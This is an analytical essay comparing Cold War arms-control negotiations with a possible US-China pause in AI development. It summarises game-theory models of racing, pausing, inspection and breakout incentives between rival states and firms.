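In May 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement that froze American and Soviet long-range missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union had more silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and more submarine tubes, but the agreement left out bombers and warheads, in which the United States led. The launcher figures below come from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's copy of the treaty protocol and from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The American bomber figure comes from the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016), and the warhead figures are Pentagon estimates for mid-1972.

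| What counts | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---:|---:|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launch tubes, upper limit | 710 | 950 |
| Missile submarines, upper limit | 44 | 62 |
| Heavy bombers, no limit | 576 (1969) | 195 (1972, with tankers) |
| Warheads and bombs, no limit | about 5,700 | about 2,500 |

A country could reach its upper limit for submarine tubes only by dismantling older launchers. At the starting levels, the Soviet Union had 2,358 launchers, 38 per cent more than the Americans' 1,710. (The reference article *SALT Treaties* puts the Soviet total at 2,348.) The Americans had more than twice as many warheads, though.

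President Richard Nixon's officials defended the terms by pointing to what each country was building. The Soviet Union was adding about 200 ICBMs a year, while the United States had not increased its missile numbers since 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have had 1,000 more ICBMs in five years. The Americans were fitting their missiles with MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. *Special SALT BriefNotes May 1972* (1972) says that MIRVs would increase the land-based Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to 2,100, and that Washington had no plans for more land-based launchers in any case. The freeze therefore stopped the Soviet build-up in launchers but let the American build-up in warheads continue.

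According to a 1973 American briefing reproduced in CVCE (2003), the agreement had frozen both sides at the levels expected for those five years. On this view, the United States had conceded nothing, because it would have had fewer launchers anyway.

Senator Henry Jackson thought the United States had conceded a great deal. According to a summary by the Office of the Historian, he argued that the agreement left the Soviet Union with a four-to-one advantage in missile payload, the weight its missiles could carry. A missile with a larger payload can carry more warheads once its owner learns to build them, and Jackson said the agreement left the Soviet Union free to do this. Other critics thought supporters relied too much on what might come later. One witness, in testimony republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), called the case for the agreements basically "promissory".

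Jackson was right that the American lead in warheads would not last. The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973, and according to Pentagon figures, by the early 1980s it had about 7,000 strategic warheads and the United States had about 9,000. The American advantage, once 2.3 to 1, had fallen to about 1.3 to 1. But SALT I did not cause the decline, since without it the Soviet Union could have put MIRVs on many more missiles. Neither side could persuade the other, probably because Nixon's officials compared the agreement with what would have happened without one, while Jackson compared it with equality.

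Jackson's lasting contribution was an amendment to the Senate's approval of SALT I. It asked the president to seek a future treaty that did not set lower limits for American intercontinental forces than for Soviet ones. The amendment thus called for equal treaty limits, a weaker requirement than equal payload or equal fighting strength.

At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal limits of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could be launchers with MIRVs. The SALT II treaty of June 1979 kept the MIRV limit and lowered the overall limit to 2,250 by the end of 1981. When the two governments exchanged data, the Soviet Union declared 2,504 launchers and bombers and the United States 2,283. To meet the shared limit of 2,250, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap 254 and the United States 33.

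The equal ceilings did not satisfy the treaty's opponents. SALT II let the Soviet Union keep 308 launchers for its largest ICBMs and allowed the United States none. Critics in the television programme *The United States and SALT* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1979) said the treaty "only appears to be equal" and did not meet the terms of the Jackson amendment. They also complained that the government had cancelled or delayed every weapons programme it had promised in return for support for SALT I. The chiefs had feared this complacency in 1963, but it was a failure to use what the agreement still permitted, and a future agreement could not easily have prevented it.

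The Senate never voted on SALT II because President Jimmy Carter asked senators to put it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Nobody knows whether equal totals would have been enough to win approval.

### Would a freeze lock in a Soviet advantage?

In January 1964, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, the United States proposed a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of US and Soviet strategic weapons. The Soviet Union refused. It had an obvious reason to, since the United States then had several times as many long-range missiles. By the early 1980s, the idea of a freeze had mass support in the United States, but this time American officials said it would make their country permanently inferior.

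Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote the nuclear freeze movement's founding appeal in 1980. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with new missiles and aircraft to carry them. The House of Representatives voted on freeze resolutions that would not have bound President Ronald Reagan, rejecting one by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982 and passing a later version by 278 to 149 in May 1983.

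Reagan told reporters in March 1982 that the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority". A year later he argued that a freeze would reward the Soviet build-up and stop the United States from replacing old weapons. His case was strongest in two areas. The Soviet Union had many more warheads than the United States on large, accurate ICBMs, which might have been able to destroy American missiles in their silos. It was also deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile aimed mainly at Western Europe. NATO had not yet deployed the new American missiles meant to counter the SS-20, and a freeze in 1982 would have prevented that deployment.

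Supporters of a freeze replied that the two arsenals were roughly equal overall. The United States had more warheads, many of them on submarines that the Soviet Union could not reliably find, so it could retaliate even after losing its silos. Supporters thought a lead in missiles that could destroy silos mattered little if both countries could still destroy each other. They also argued that a freeze would stop the next generation of accurate missiles on both sides, including the American MX and Trident II, which they feared would tempt each government to strike first in a crisis.

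Reagan's own commission on strategic forces, chaired by the retired general Brent Scowcroft, gave some support to this reply. It reported in April 1983 that the Soviet Union could not easily destroy American bombers and silo-based missiles in the same attack without giving one or the other enough warning to launch. The commission still recommended deploying the MX missile, to show Moscow that the United States had the will to compete and to give Moscow a reason to negotiate.

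Jackson and Senator John Warner, with Reagan's support, proposed a compromise in which both sides would negotiate first and then freeze their arsenals at equal and much lower levels. This would have removed the inequality before the freeze began. But it would also have allowed both governments to keep building while they argued about what equality meant, which had already taken them seven years in SALT II.

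NATO began deploying its missiles late in 1983, and four years later the Soviet Union agreed to give up the SS-20. Opponents of the freeze could reasonably say that holding out had worked. Holding out was risky, though, because the Soviet delegation first walked out of the talks, and nobody could have known in 1983 that Mikhail Gorbachev would come to power in 1985.

### A quarrel over 150,000 soldiers

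The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions opened in Vienna in October 1973. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, discussed troops in the two Germanies, the Low Countries, Poland and Czechoslovakia. NATO wanted a common ceiling of 700,000 ground troops for each alliance. The Pact preferred roughly equal cuts, which would have kept its lead in troop numbers.

In 1978 the Warsaw Pact accepted in principle a common ceiling of 700,000 ground troops, but the two alliances still disagreed about how many soldiers the Pact already had. The Pact had reported 805,000 ground troops in the area in 1976, about 150,000 fewer than NATO's estimate. NATO put its own forces at about 790,000, so it would need to remove about 90,000 soldiers to reach the ceiling. The Pact would need to remove 105,000 by its own count, but about 255,000 by NATO's.

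Some of the difference between the NATO and Pact counts may have come from how each side decided who was a soldier, since each gave uniformed men some jobs that civilians did on the other side. Neither side could easily compromise. Splitting the difference would have produced a number that nobody believed. Accepting NATO's number would have meant the Pact admitting that it had issued false figures, while accepting the Pact's would have left out some 150,000 soldiers that NATO believed existed.

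In December 1985, NATO offered to set aside the dispute over troop numbers. The United States would withdraw 5,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union 11,500, and inspectors would then help establish how many remained. The Warsaw Pact objected to so much inspection, and the talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

A common ceiling would not have been equal in every way, even with perfect data. Soviet troops leaving East Germany would have moved only a few hundred miles by rail, while American troops would have crossed the Atlantic, so NATO worried that Soviet troops could return faster. Even without an agreement, Western governments could cite the talks when American senators, led by Mike Mansfield, wanted to bring soldiers home without any Soviet concession.

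### Why Moscow accepted the larger cuts

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the 1991 deadline, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The difference in warheads was larger, because each Soviet SS-20 missile carried three.

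Reagan proposed in 1981 that neither side have any intermediate-range missiles in Europe. NATO's new missiles were then only planned, and Moscow dismissed the proposal as one-sided. By 1987 American missiles were in Europe, and the Pershing II could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes, while the Soviet SS-20 could not reach most of the United States. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but it gave up missiles that mostly threatened American allies in return for the removal of missiles that threatened its own territory. A Soviet general could defend that exchange, although many of Gorbachev's generals disliked it.

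A limit of zero was also much easier to check than a higher ceiling, because finding a single missile was enough to prove a violation. With a limit of 300, an inspector who found one missile would also need to know where the other 299 were. The treaty also let inspectors visit bases and watch the gates of a missile factory in each country, which Soviet leaders before Gorbachev would have rejected as spying.

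Tanks were harder, because neither alliance wanted to give them up entirely. The alliances published competing counts for Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals shortly before negotiating the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). That treaty, signed in November 1990, allowed 20,000 tanks on each side. The last two columns show what each count would have required:

| Who counted | NATO tanks | Pact tanks | NATO's cut | Pact's cut |
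|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NATO, November 1988 | 16,424 | 51,500 | None | 31,500 |
| Warsaw Pact, January 1989 | 30,690 | 59,470 | 10,690 | 39,470 |

The two alliances' tank counts differed partly because NATO left out tanks in storage. The gap was wider than the one between their troop figures had ever been in the earlier Vienna talks, but this time they still reached a treaty, because both agreed that the Pact had far more tanks. The treaty also limited each alliance to 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Inspectors can count these more easily than soldiers, who can take off their uniforms or move to other jobs.

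Soviet policy changed under Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on the army and needed better relations with the West to do so. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut 500,000 soldiers and withdraw or scrap 10,000 tanks in Europe without asking for anything in return. His government said it needed only enough strength to defend itself. A lead in tanks was worth less to a government that did not plan to attack, and that lead gave NATO a reason to arm.

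The collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989 mattered at least as much. The Soviet Union could no longer count on Polish or Czechoslovak tanks, and several of its allies were asking its troops to leave. By signing, it secured limits on NATO forces, including the army of a united Germany, while giving up forces it might have had to withdraw anyway. Before the treaty took effect, it also moved thousands of tanks east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply.

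These treaties are therefore weak evidence that a leader will give up its advantage for equality alone. The Soviet Union accepted equal limits when its lead had become expensive, less useful and likely to shrink. A government with a growing lead in a technology it expects to be decisive would be in almost the opposite position.

### China declines to join

In 2020 the Trump administration wanted China to join its nuclear talks with Russia. On 8 July Fu Cong, head of arms control at China's Foreign Ministry, said China would gladly take part "the next day" if the United States cut its nuclear arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen (Associated Press, 2020).

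The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet* put the U.S. and Russian arsenals at about 6,000 warheads each, including retired ones, and China's at roughly 300. Wu (2019) had used stockpiles of 3,800 for the United States, 4,350 for Russia and 290 for China. Leaving out retired warheads cuts the American advantage over China from about 20 to 1 to 13 to 1, but China's arsenal is far smaller than the other two by either count.

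None of the usual rules could have satisfied everyone. A freeze would have kept China at a twentieth, or at best a thirteenth, of the American total. A common ceiling at the American level would have allowed China to build thousands of warheads, which Washington was trying to prevent. A ceiling at the Chinese level would have required the United States and Russia to destroy more than nine tenths of their warheads. In another interview, on the Chinese Foreign Ministry's website, Fu said that there was no "fair and equitable basis" for China to join, and that American cuts on that scale might not happen in his lifetime.

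Fu's offer carried no risk for China, since he expected the Americans to refuse it. The State Department responded by welcoming China's willingness to negotiate, but within a day China's Foreign Ministry said it had expressed no such willingness (Huang, 2020, *US 'trilateral negotiations' a 'political trick'*). Fu thought Washington's invitation was also insincere, and called it a ploy to divert attention while the United States walked away from its treaty with Russia (China Daily, 2020).

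The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads by mid-2024. If Beijing was already planning this expansion in 2020, it had another reason to avoid talks besides the unfairness Fu complained of, because any freeze would have stopped the expansion. Both reasons could be genuine. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the gap between the two countries is much smaller there. The United States might one day accept a common ceiling close to its own level of AI capability, but it would never have cut its nuclear arsenal to 300 warheads.

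### Whose weapons count

Soviet negotiators repeatedly objected that the United States had allies with their own nuclear weapons or with American ones on their soil. France began testing in 1960, during the moratorium, which it had never joined. Moscow warned that continued French tests might force it to resume its own. Moscow Radio later claimed that the United States had collected data from the French tests, according to NZPA-Reuter's *New Russian Test Biggest Yet*. If so, the United States, already in the lead, was learning from tests it had promised not to conduct itself.

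According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, American commitments to allies made it hard to define equal forces in the SALT talks, because the United States kept nuclear-armed aircraft in Europe and Asia that could reach the Soviet Union. Moscow wanted to count these aircraft in SALT II, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Washington said they were there to defend its allies.

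The treaty's definitions mostly favoured the American view. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, published by the American Presidency Project, defined an ICBM as having a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the continental parts of the two countries. Missiles that could reach only London or Tokyo did not count, even if people there saw them as a threat. This excluded the SS-20, which soon became the main European complaint about Soviet forces.

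One Soviet bomber, the Backfire, had a disputed range and did not fit the definitions neatly. The two governments left it out of the totals, and Brezhnev confirmed in writing that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year (statement reproduced in Federation of American Scientists 1979). The compromise limited production of the bomber without settling how to classify it, which may be a useful precedent for AI systems whose capabilities the parties cannot agree on.

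The INF Treaty did not cover British and French missiles, although the Soviet Union had demanded for years that they be included. West Germany separately promised to dismantle its 72 shorter-range Pershing missiles, whose warheads belonged to the United States. The CFE Treaty instead counted weapons by alliance. This worked badly after the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and several of its members later joined NATO, because equal totals for the two groups no longer reflected a balance that Russia cared about. Russia stopped observing the treaty in 2007.

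An AI agreement between the United States and China would have to deal early with developers based in other countries. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London, and a Chinese negotiator would want to know which country's limit applied to it.

### The agreements nobody tried

These disputes are well documented because governments negotiated over them or at least voted on them. A leading state that privately decided a freeze would require it to give up too much may have left only a memo, and a trailing state that never expected a fair offer may have left even less. The record therefore probably overstates how often rivals with unequal forces can agree on terms, and it cannot show how often worries about relative standing stopped them from trying.

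The failure to ban MIRVs is a partial exception. In 1970 the United States offered to ban both the missiles and their flight tests. It had already been conducting such tests for two years, and the Soviet Union had not. It also insisted on inspections that Moscow was sure to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production but not tests, so that it could catch up in knowledge first. Each proposal suited the government that made it, and neither government pressed very hard for a compromise. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

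The surviving records are also lopsided. American archives contain candid arguments among Kennedy's advisers, including the remark that the United States had favoured a test ban because it was ahead. Historians have fewer such documents from the Soviet side, and the Soviet evidence in this section is mostly what officials such as Khrushchev and Tsarapkin wanted foreigners to hear. It is therefore easier to explain why a state that was ahead accepted a limit than why one that was behind did, although an AI agreement would need both kinds of state to accept.

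## Formal models of who would accept a pause, and for how long

Game theorists model who would accept a limit by writing down what each side stands to gain or lose, assuming that each does what serves it best, and working out which agreements both would keep. Nobody has measured how much a government values leading in AI, so the modelers invent most of their numbers.

Later work mostly starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chance of finishing first by skimping on safety. More teams, or more enmity between them, can make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, the danger also rises when the teams know more about each other, perhaps because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong motive to cut corners. However, each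 team chooses its safety level only once and cannot agree to a pause.

### Why the follower is harder to persuade

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states that each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing to make development as safe as possible. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all economically relevant work. One state eventually wins even if both pause, so a state can win safely, lose safely to its rival, or suffer a catastrophe along with everyone else.

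The payoffs and odds depend on these quantities:

- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all). Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W.
- C is the cost of losing control of superintelligence, compared with the value of a safe win. Both states suffer it, whoever is responsible.
- s is the chance that a winner who raced avoids a catastrophe. A winner who paused always avoids one.
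- P_lose is a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice.
- B is the boost a state gets from racing while its rival pauses. It equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

A state prefers a joint pause to racing alone if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P_lose − 1

The same condition applies to both states, but the follower has the larger P_lose and so needs a higher C. The table gives the lowest C at which each state would keep to a joint pause if the leader had a 30 per cent chance of losing and the follower 70 per cent.

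| Assumptions | Leader | Follower |
|---|---:|---:|
| W = 1, s = 0.85, B = 1.5 (used in the paper) | 0.55 | 2.63 |
| W = 1, s = 0.95, B = 0.5 | 1.36 | 4.51 |
| W = 1, s = 0.8, B = 1 | −0.05 | 1.21 |
| W = 2, s = 0.8, B = 1 | 0.90 | 3.42 |

In the top row, the follower keeps to the pause only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 2.63 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The leader's threshold is only 0.55. The follower has more to gain from racing alone, which would raise its chance of winning from 30 to 66 per cent, compared with a rise from 70 to 91 per cent for the leader. It would also be less likely to cause a catastrophe by racing alone (10 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the leader), because only the winner's precautions affect the risk and the follower would still lose a third of the time.

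The threshold of −0.05 in the third row means that the leader would keep to a joint pause even if losing control did no harm beyond the lost prize. Roussel and colleagues let C exceed 1, because extinction could be far worse than any prize is good, but they cap W at 1, so a safe defeat is never worse than getting nothing. A government that expected a victorious rival to subjugate it might consider defeat worse than that. The last row goes beyond the paper's cap and sets W at 2, which makes a safe defeat as bad as a safe win is good. Both thresholds then rise a great deal.

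The choice of s matters about as much. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent risk on surveys of AI researchers, but they also mention median forecasts of around 5 per cent for human extinction. With a 5 per cent risk, the follower's threshold rises from 2.63 to 4.51. Greater uncertainty about the technology lowers the thresholds. If σ doubles and the capability gap stays the same, those in the top row fall to 0.39 for the leader and 1.13 for the follower, because racing then improves each side's odds less.

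A follower that is willing to pause still has to trust the leader to pause too. In the top row's case, when C is between 2.63 and 4.92, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so each state does what it expects the other to do. When C is above 4.92, the leader would pause even if the follower raced, and the follower would then pause too.

In this model, a wider lead makes the follower less willing to pause. If the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it would pause alone once C reached 0.97, but the follower would race until C reached 3.66. McGuire and Anthropic both expect a larger American lead to make China readier to talk, and the model implies the opposite. But it leaves out their mechanism, because neither state can react to the other. Whatever the cost of a catastrophe, each state would prefer both pausing to both racing, so a follower that expected its breakout to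 restart the leader's programme in time would gain nothing from breaking out.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states see the potential harm from losing control of AI as growing, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters, safety institutes founded since 2023, and polls, including one in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. Most of this evidence comes from American and British politics and public opinion, but the follower's threshold for accepting a moratorium is the hardest to meet. Two of the researchers also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

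### When rivals can hide their best models

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time, from a full stop to a maximum, and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate below that maximum. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

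Whether the firms hold back depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens if they race. Let α be how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how much its rival's progress lowers it, both measured proportionally. Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms value the extra growth from racing more than the safety they would gain by keeping pace with safety research, and no pacing arrangement lasts. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, a firm would want to slow down for a while even if its rival always raced. Between these values, pacing and racing can both persist, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

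In the equilibrium that leads to pacing, the follower always races. The leader may race for a while too, but then waits for safety research or the follower to catch up. Once the firms are level, they advance together at the speed of safety research. If safety is too far behind, the leader races forever and keeps its lead. Pacing in this equilibrium therefore requires the leader to give up its advantage, which Amodei hopes the United States can avoid. Fudenberg and Koh do not show that every arrangement must end in equality, but their account of how unequal firms start pacing gives a leader little reason to expect that it can pace and keep its lead.

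They then add a delay between building a model and releasing it. Until the release, rivals cannot see how capable the model is. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can therefore race unseen for the length of the delay and gain a lead before its rival finds out. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. The rival can then race too, but with both at maximum speed, the gap never closes. A longer delay makes the lead larger and cheating more attractive.

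The delay decides the outcome only at intermediate levels of hazard. When the hazard is low, pacing fails even with a very short delay, and when it is high enough, pacing can survive a delay of any length. In between, the longest delay that pacing can survive rises steeply with the hazard. With α = 2, β = 1 and the other values that Fudenberg and Koh use in one of their examples, but a constant hazard, raising the hazard by 50 per cent, from 0.6 to 0.9, raises this limit about sevenfold, from 0.09 to 0.61 of the model's units of time.

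Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the firms as a remedy, because they could report on models before release. Amodei proposed the same thing to check safety commitments. In this model, the evaluators also protect each firm's relative standing by shortening the time a rival can pull ahead unnoticed. They would not guarantee pacing, because two firms that expect each other to race will still race, however short that time is.

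The model assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree on it, which is hard to accept for AI because experts' estimates of the danger differ enormously. A firm that privately thought the hazard was low would see no reason to hold back, whatever evaluators reported. The result on delays also assumes that the two firms start exactly level, so it does not show how much delay a leader and a distant follower could tolerate. On the other hand, the firms in the model care about disaster only because it would end their profits. Firms that also cared about harm to others would find pacing easier to sustain.

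The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can't use later news about a rival because they have already fixed their safety levels, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a breach, so this result need not contradict that paper's warning that information is dangerous. Information has less clear effects in a case from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), where each firm can stop only once, permanently, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If the news travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes. Faster news usually helps, but when the firms trust each other only moderately, it can at first make things worse, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop unconditionally. A reversible pause avoids part of this problem but brings back the danger of cheating.

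### How long a leader can stand still

Gan examines how long rivals would keep to a pause. In Gan's scenario, the leader has just built AI that can automate machine learning engineering, and at full speed would need 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower is six months behind. Each country's compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so that pace doubles once a year.

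The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining capability gap each month and so contributes less as the gap narrows. With constant research speeds, the time the follower needs to draw level after the leader stops is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u compares the follower's progress from diffusion with its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. When diffusion supplies 80 per cent of the progress, u is about 4 and catching up takes roughly twice the lag. A leader six months ahead could then halt for a year without losing first place. With no diffusion at all, it could halt for only six months.

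This does not show that the United States could safely stop for a year, because Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan then worked backwards to find how much diffusion would make them consistent, which was 81 per cent in the full model. With the catch-up time still at 12 months, the simpler formula would imply 58 per cent if the lag were eight months and 94 per cent if it were four. An independent measurement of diffusion would therefore be a serious test of the model.

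Because the follower depends heavily on diffusion, a leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead with very little research. At the same level of capability, the follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's full speed. The leader keeps first place if it devotes at least 0.86 per cent of its compute to research on more capable AI, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. If it devotes only 0.5 per cent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

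Staying ahead does not make the world safe, though. Gan tested a rule that makes researchers use a model from some months earlier, which resembles the waiting period Anthropic wants Congress to impose. If only the leader adopts it, the chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe falls from 75 to 68 per cent, but the global chance rises from 80 to 87 per cent. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's figure to 65 per cent and raises the global one to 97 per cent. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and let the follower's less safe systems catch up. The leader does better by spreading the slowdown over the whole period. If it devotes 5 per cent of its compute to capability research and 25 per cent to safety throughout, the global chance is 41 per cent.

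These comparisons assume that the follower races at full speed and learns about safety at half the leader's rate. Chinese developers might be slower or more cautious than the follower in Gan's model, so the comparisons are a reason to be careful about a purely American waiting period but not strong evidence against one.

In Gan's model, if both countries pause and continue safety research, the global chance of catastrophe falls to 27 per cent with a 12-month pause, 7 per cent with 24 months, and 2.3 per cent with 36. Most of that benefit depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening. If the follower carries on until it finishes too, a 24-month pause leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 99 per cent in a race.

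### A pause that gets harder to keep

To find out whether the two countries would keep a joint pause, Gan gives both the same payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---:|---:|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country's payoff combines the value of surviving (1), the value of strategic control (4), the cost of development and the risk of catastrophe. That risk is 10 per cent if neither country advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. A joint pause gives each country half of the control, so its payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2), minus 0.2 for the cost of the delay, or 2.5. Without monitoring, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both advance and each gets 1.0.

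The countries can pay for monitoring to prevent this. If inspectors catch a breakout in time, the other country can restart, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. A country considering a breakout therefore compares a certain 2.5 with a gamble. If inspectors have about a 32 per cent chance of catching it in time, the gamble is also worth 2.5 on average, so the country expects no gain from breaking out.

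Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because that is all it gains from cooperating instead of racing. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 funds inspections that would take 18 months on average to expose a continuing breakout. Inspectors working at that rate need 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window, to have a 32 per cent chance of exposing it. If the response window is any shorter, deterring a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth.

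Gan uses the follower's catch-up time as the response window. It starts at 12 months and shrinks as both countries add compute.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

In the model, racing is worth 1.00. The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspections. Neither country has cheated by then, and the capability gap is the same as on the first day, so a government that watched only the gap would see no warning.

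Gan's agreement sets a very low standard of monitoring. A 32 per cent chance of detection removes the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if the two countries spent the full 1.5 each at the start, inspectors would have only a 49 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time. The price of monitoring would have to fall to less than a third of Gan's figure to give them a 90 per cent chance on the first day. The American Joint Chiefs held in 1963 that even successful cheating must not seriously affect the military balance. A government that took this view would reject Gan's agreement from the start, even if it removed the incentive to cheat.

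### What moves the date

Gan recalculates the date with different assumptions. The most informative cases are these:

| Assumption changed | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---:|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
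| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's early progress | 2.5 |
| Equal rivals, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

The cost of monitoring matters most because it applies from the first day. If it doubled, the countries would need a window of almost 14 months, but they begin with only 12. If it halved, they would need 3.45 months. The game would then end at month 31.8, because Gan's pause lasts 36 months and a breakout begun later would not succeed before the scheduled restart.

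Under matched safety research, the follower commits to the same safety programme as the leader, and inspectors check it. In Gan's simulations, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same reduction to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which makes the agreement more valuable and a breakout less tempting. The critical window falls to 5.44 months. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety programme adds no more than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring. In the model, safety research never makes anyone's AI more capable. If some of it did in practice, the follower could catch up faster, and part of the extra time would be lost.

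Rivals that are more alike have less time to respond. In the row where diffusion supplies 41 per cent of the follower's early progress, the follower is still six months behind but has more compute and does more of its own research. Progress from that research does not slow as the follower approaches the leader, so at the start it could catch up in 7.6 months instead of 12. Between countries of equal capability, a breakout puts the cheater ahead immediately, and the outcome depends on how large a lead the other country can recover from. If it cannot recover from a six-month lead, no agreement is possible at Gan's prices.

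A lead therefore makes an agreement easier to police, because the follower has to erase the lead before it can benefit from a breakout. But a leader may also expect to win more if the race resumes. When Gan gives the leader 60 per cent of the control instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and the last date falls to month 2.9. If the leader gets 45 per cent, the date moves to month 25.7. Roussel and colleagues found the same reluctance in a follower with poor odds. Gan does not connect the size of the lead to the division of control, so the model cannot show whether a wider American lead would help or hurt an agreement with China. A leader could offset the follower's reluctance by promising it a larger share of AI's benefits, if the promise were credible.

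The leader can also try to widen the response window. Halving the rate of diffusion, for instance by securing methods better, raises the follower's initial catch-up time by 2.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as tighter chip controls might, raises it by 1.3 months. These results seem to favour protecting secrets over restricting chips, but the model starts with a follower that gets most of its progress from diffusion. Gan also does not estimate what either policy would cost or whether it would work.

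### Assumptions that could overturn the result

Gan says the calibration is illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. The decline in catch-up time is more robust than the date, because it follows from compute growing while capabilities are frozen. If the leader would need 36 months at full speed instead of 18, cooperation lasts only slightly longer, until month 19.1.

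Gan's assumption that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive is more doubtful. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day and is never caught still finishes second. Once it is in front, it has nobody to learn from, and the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and finishes first at month 39.6. A breakout of this kind is worth attempting only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because the follower could use it to coerce or disable its rival.

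The leader could also cheat. Gan's main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond, even though the leader's compute is growing too. If the leader's breakout instead becomes decisive once the leader has gained as much as the first 12 months at full speed would bring, the follower's time to respond shrinks faster than the leader's, and cooperation ends at month 12.4. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably use this version as the main case.

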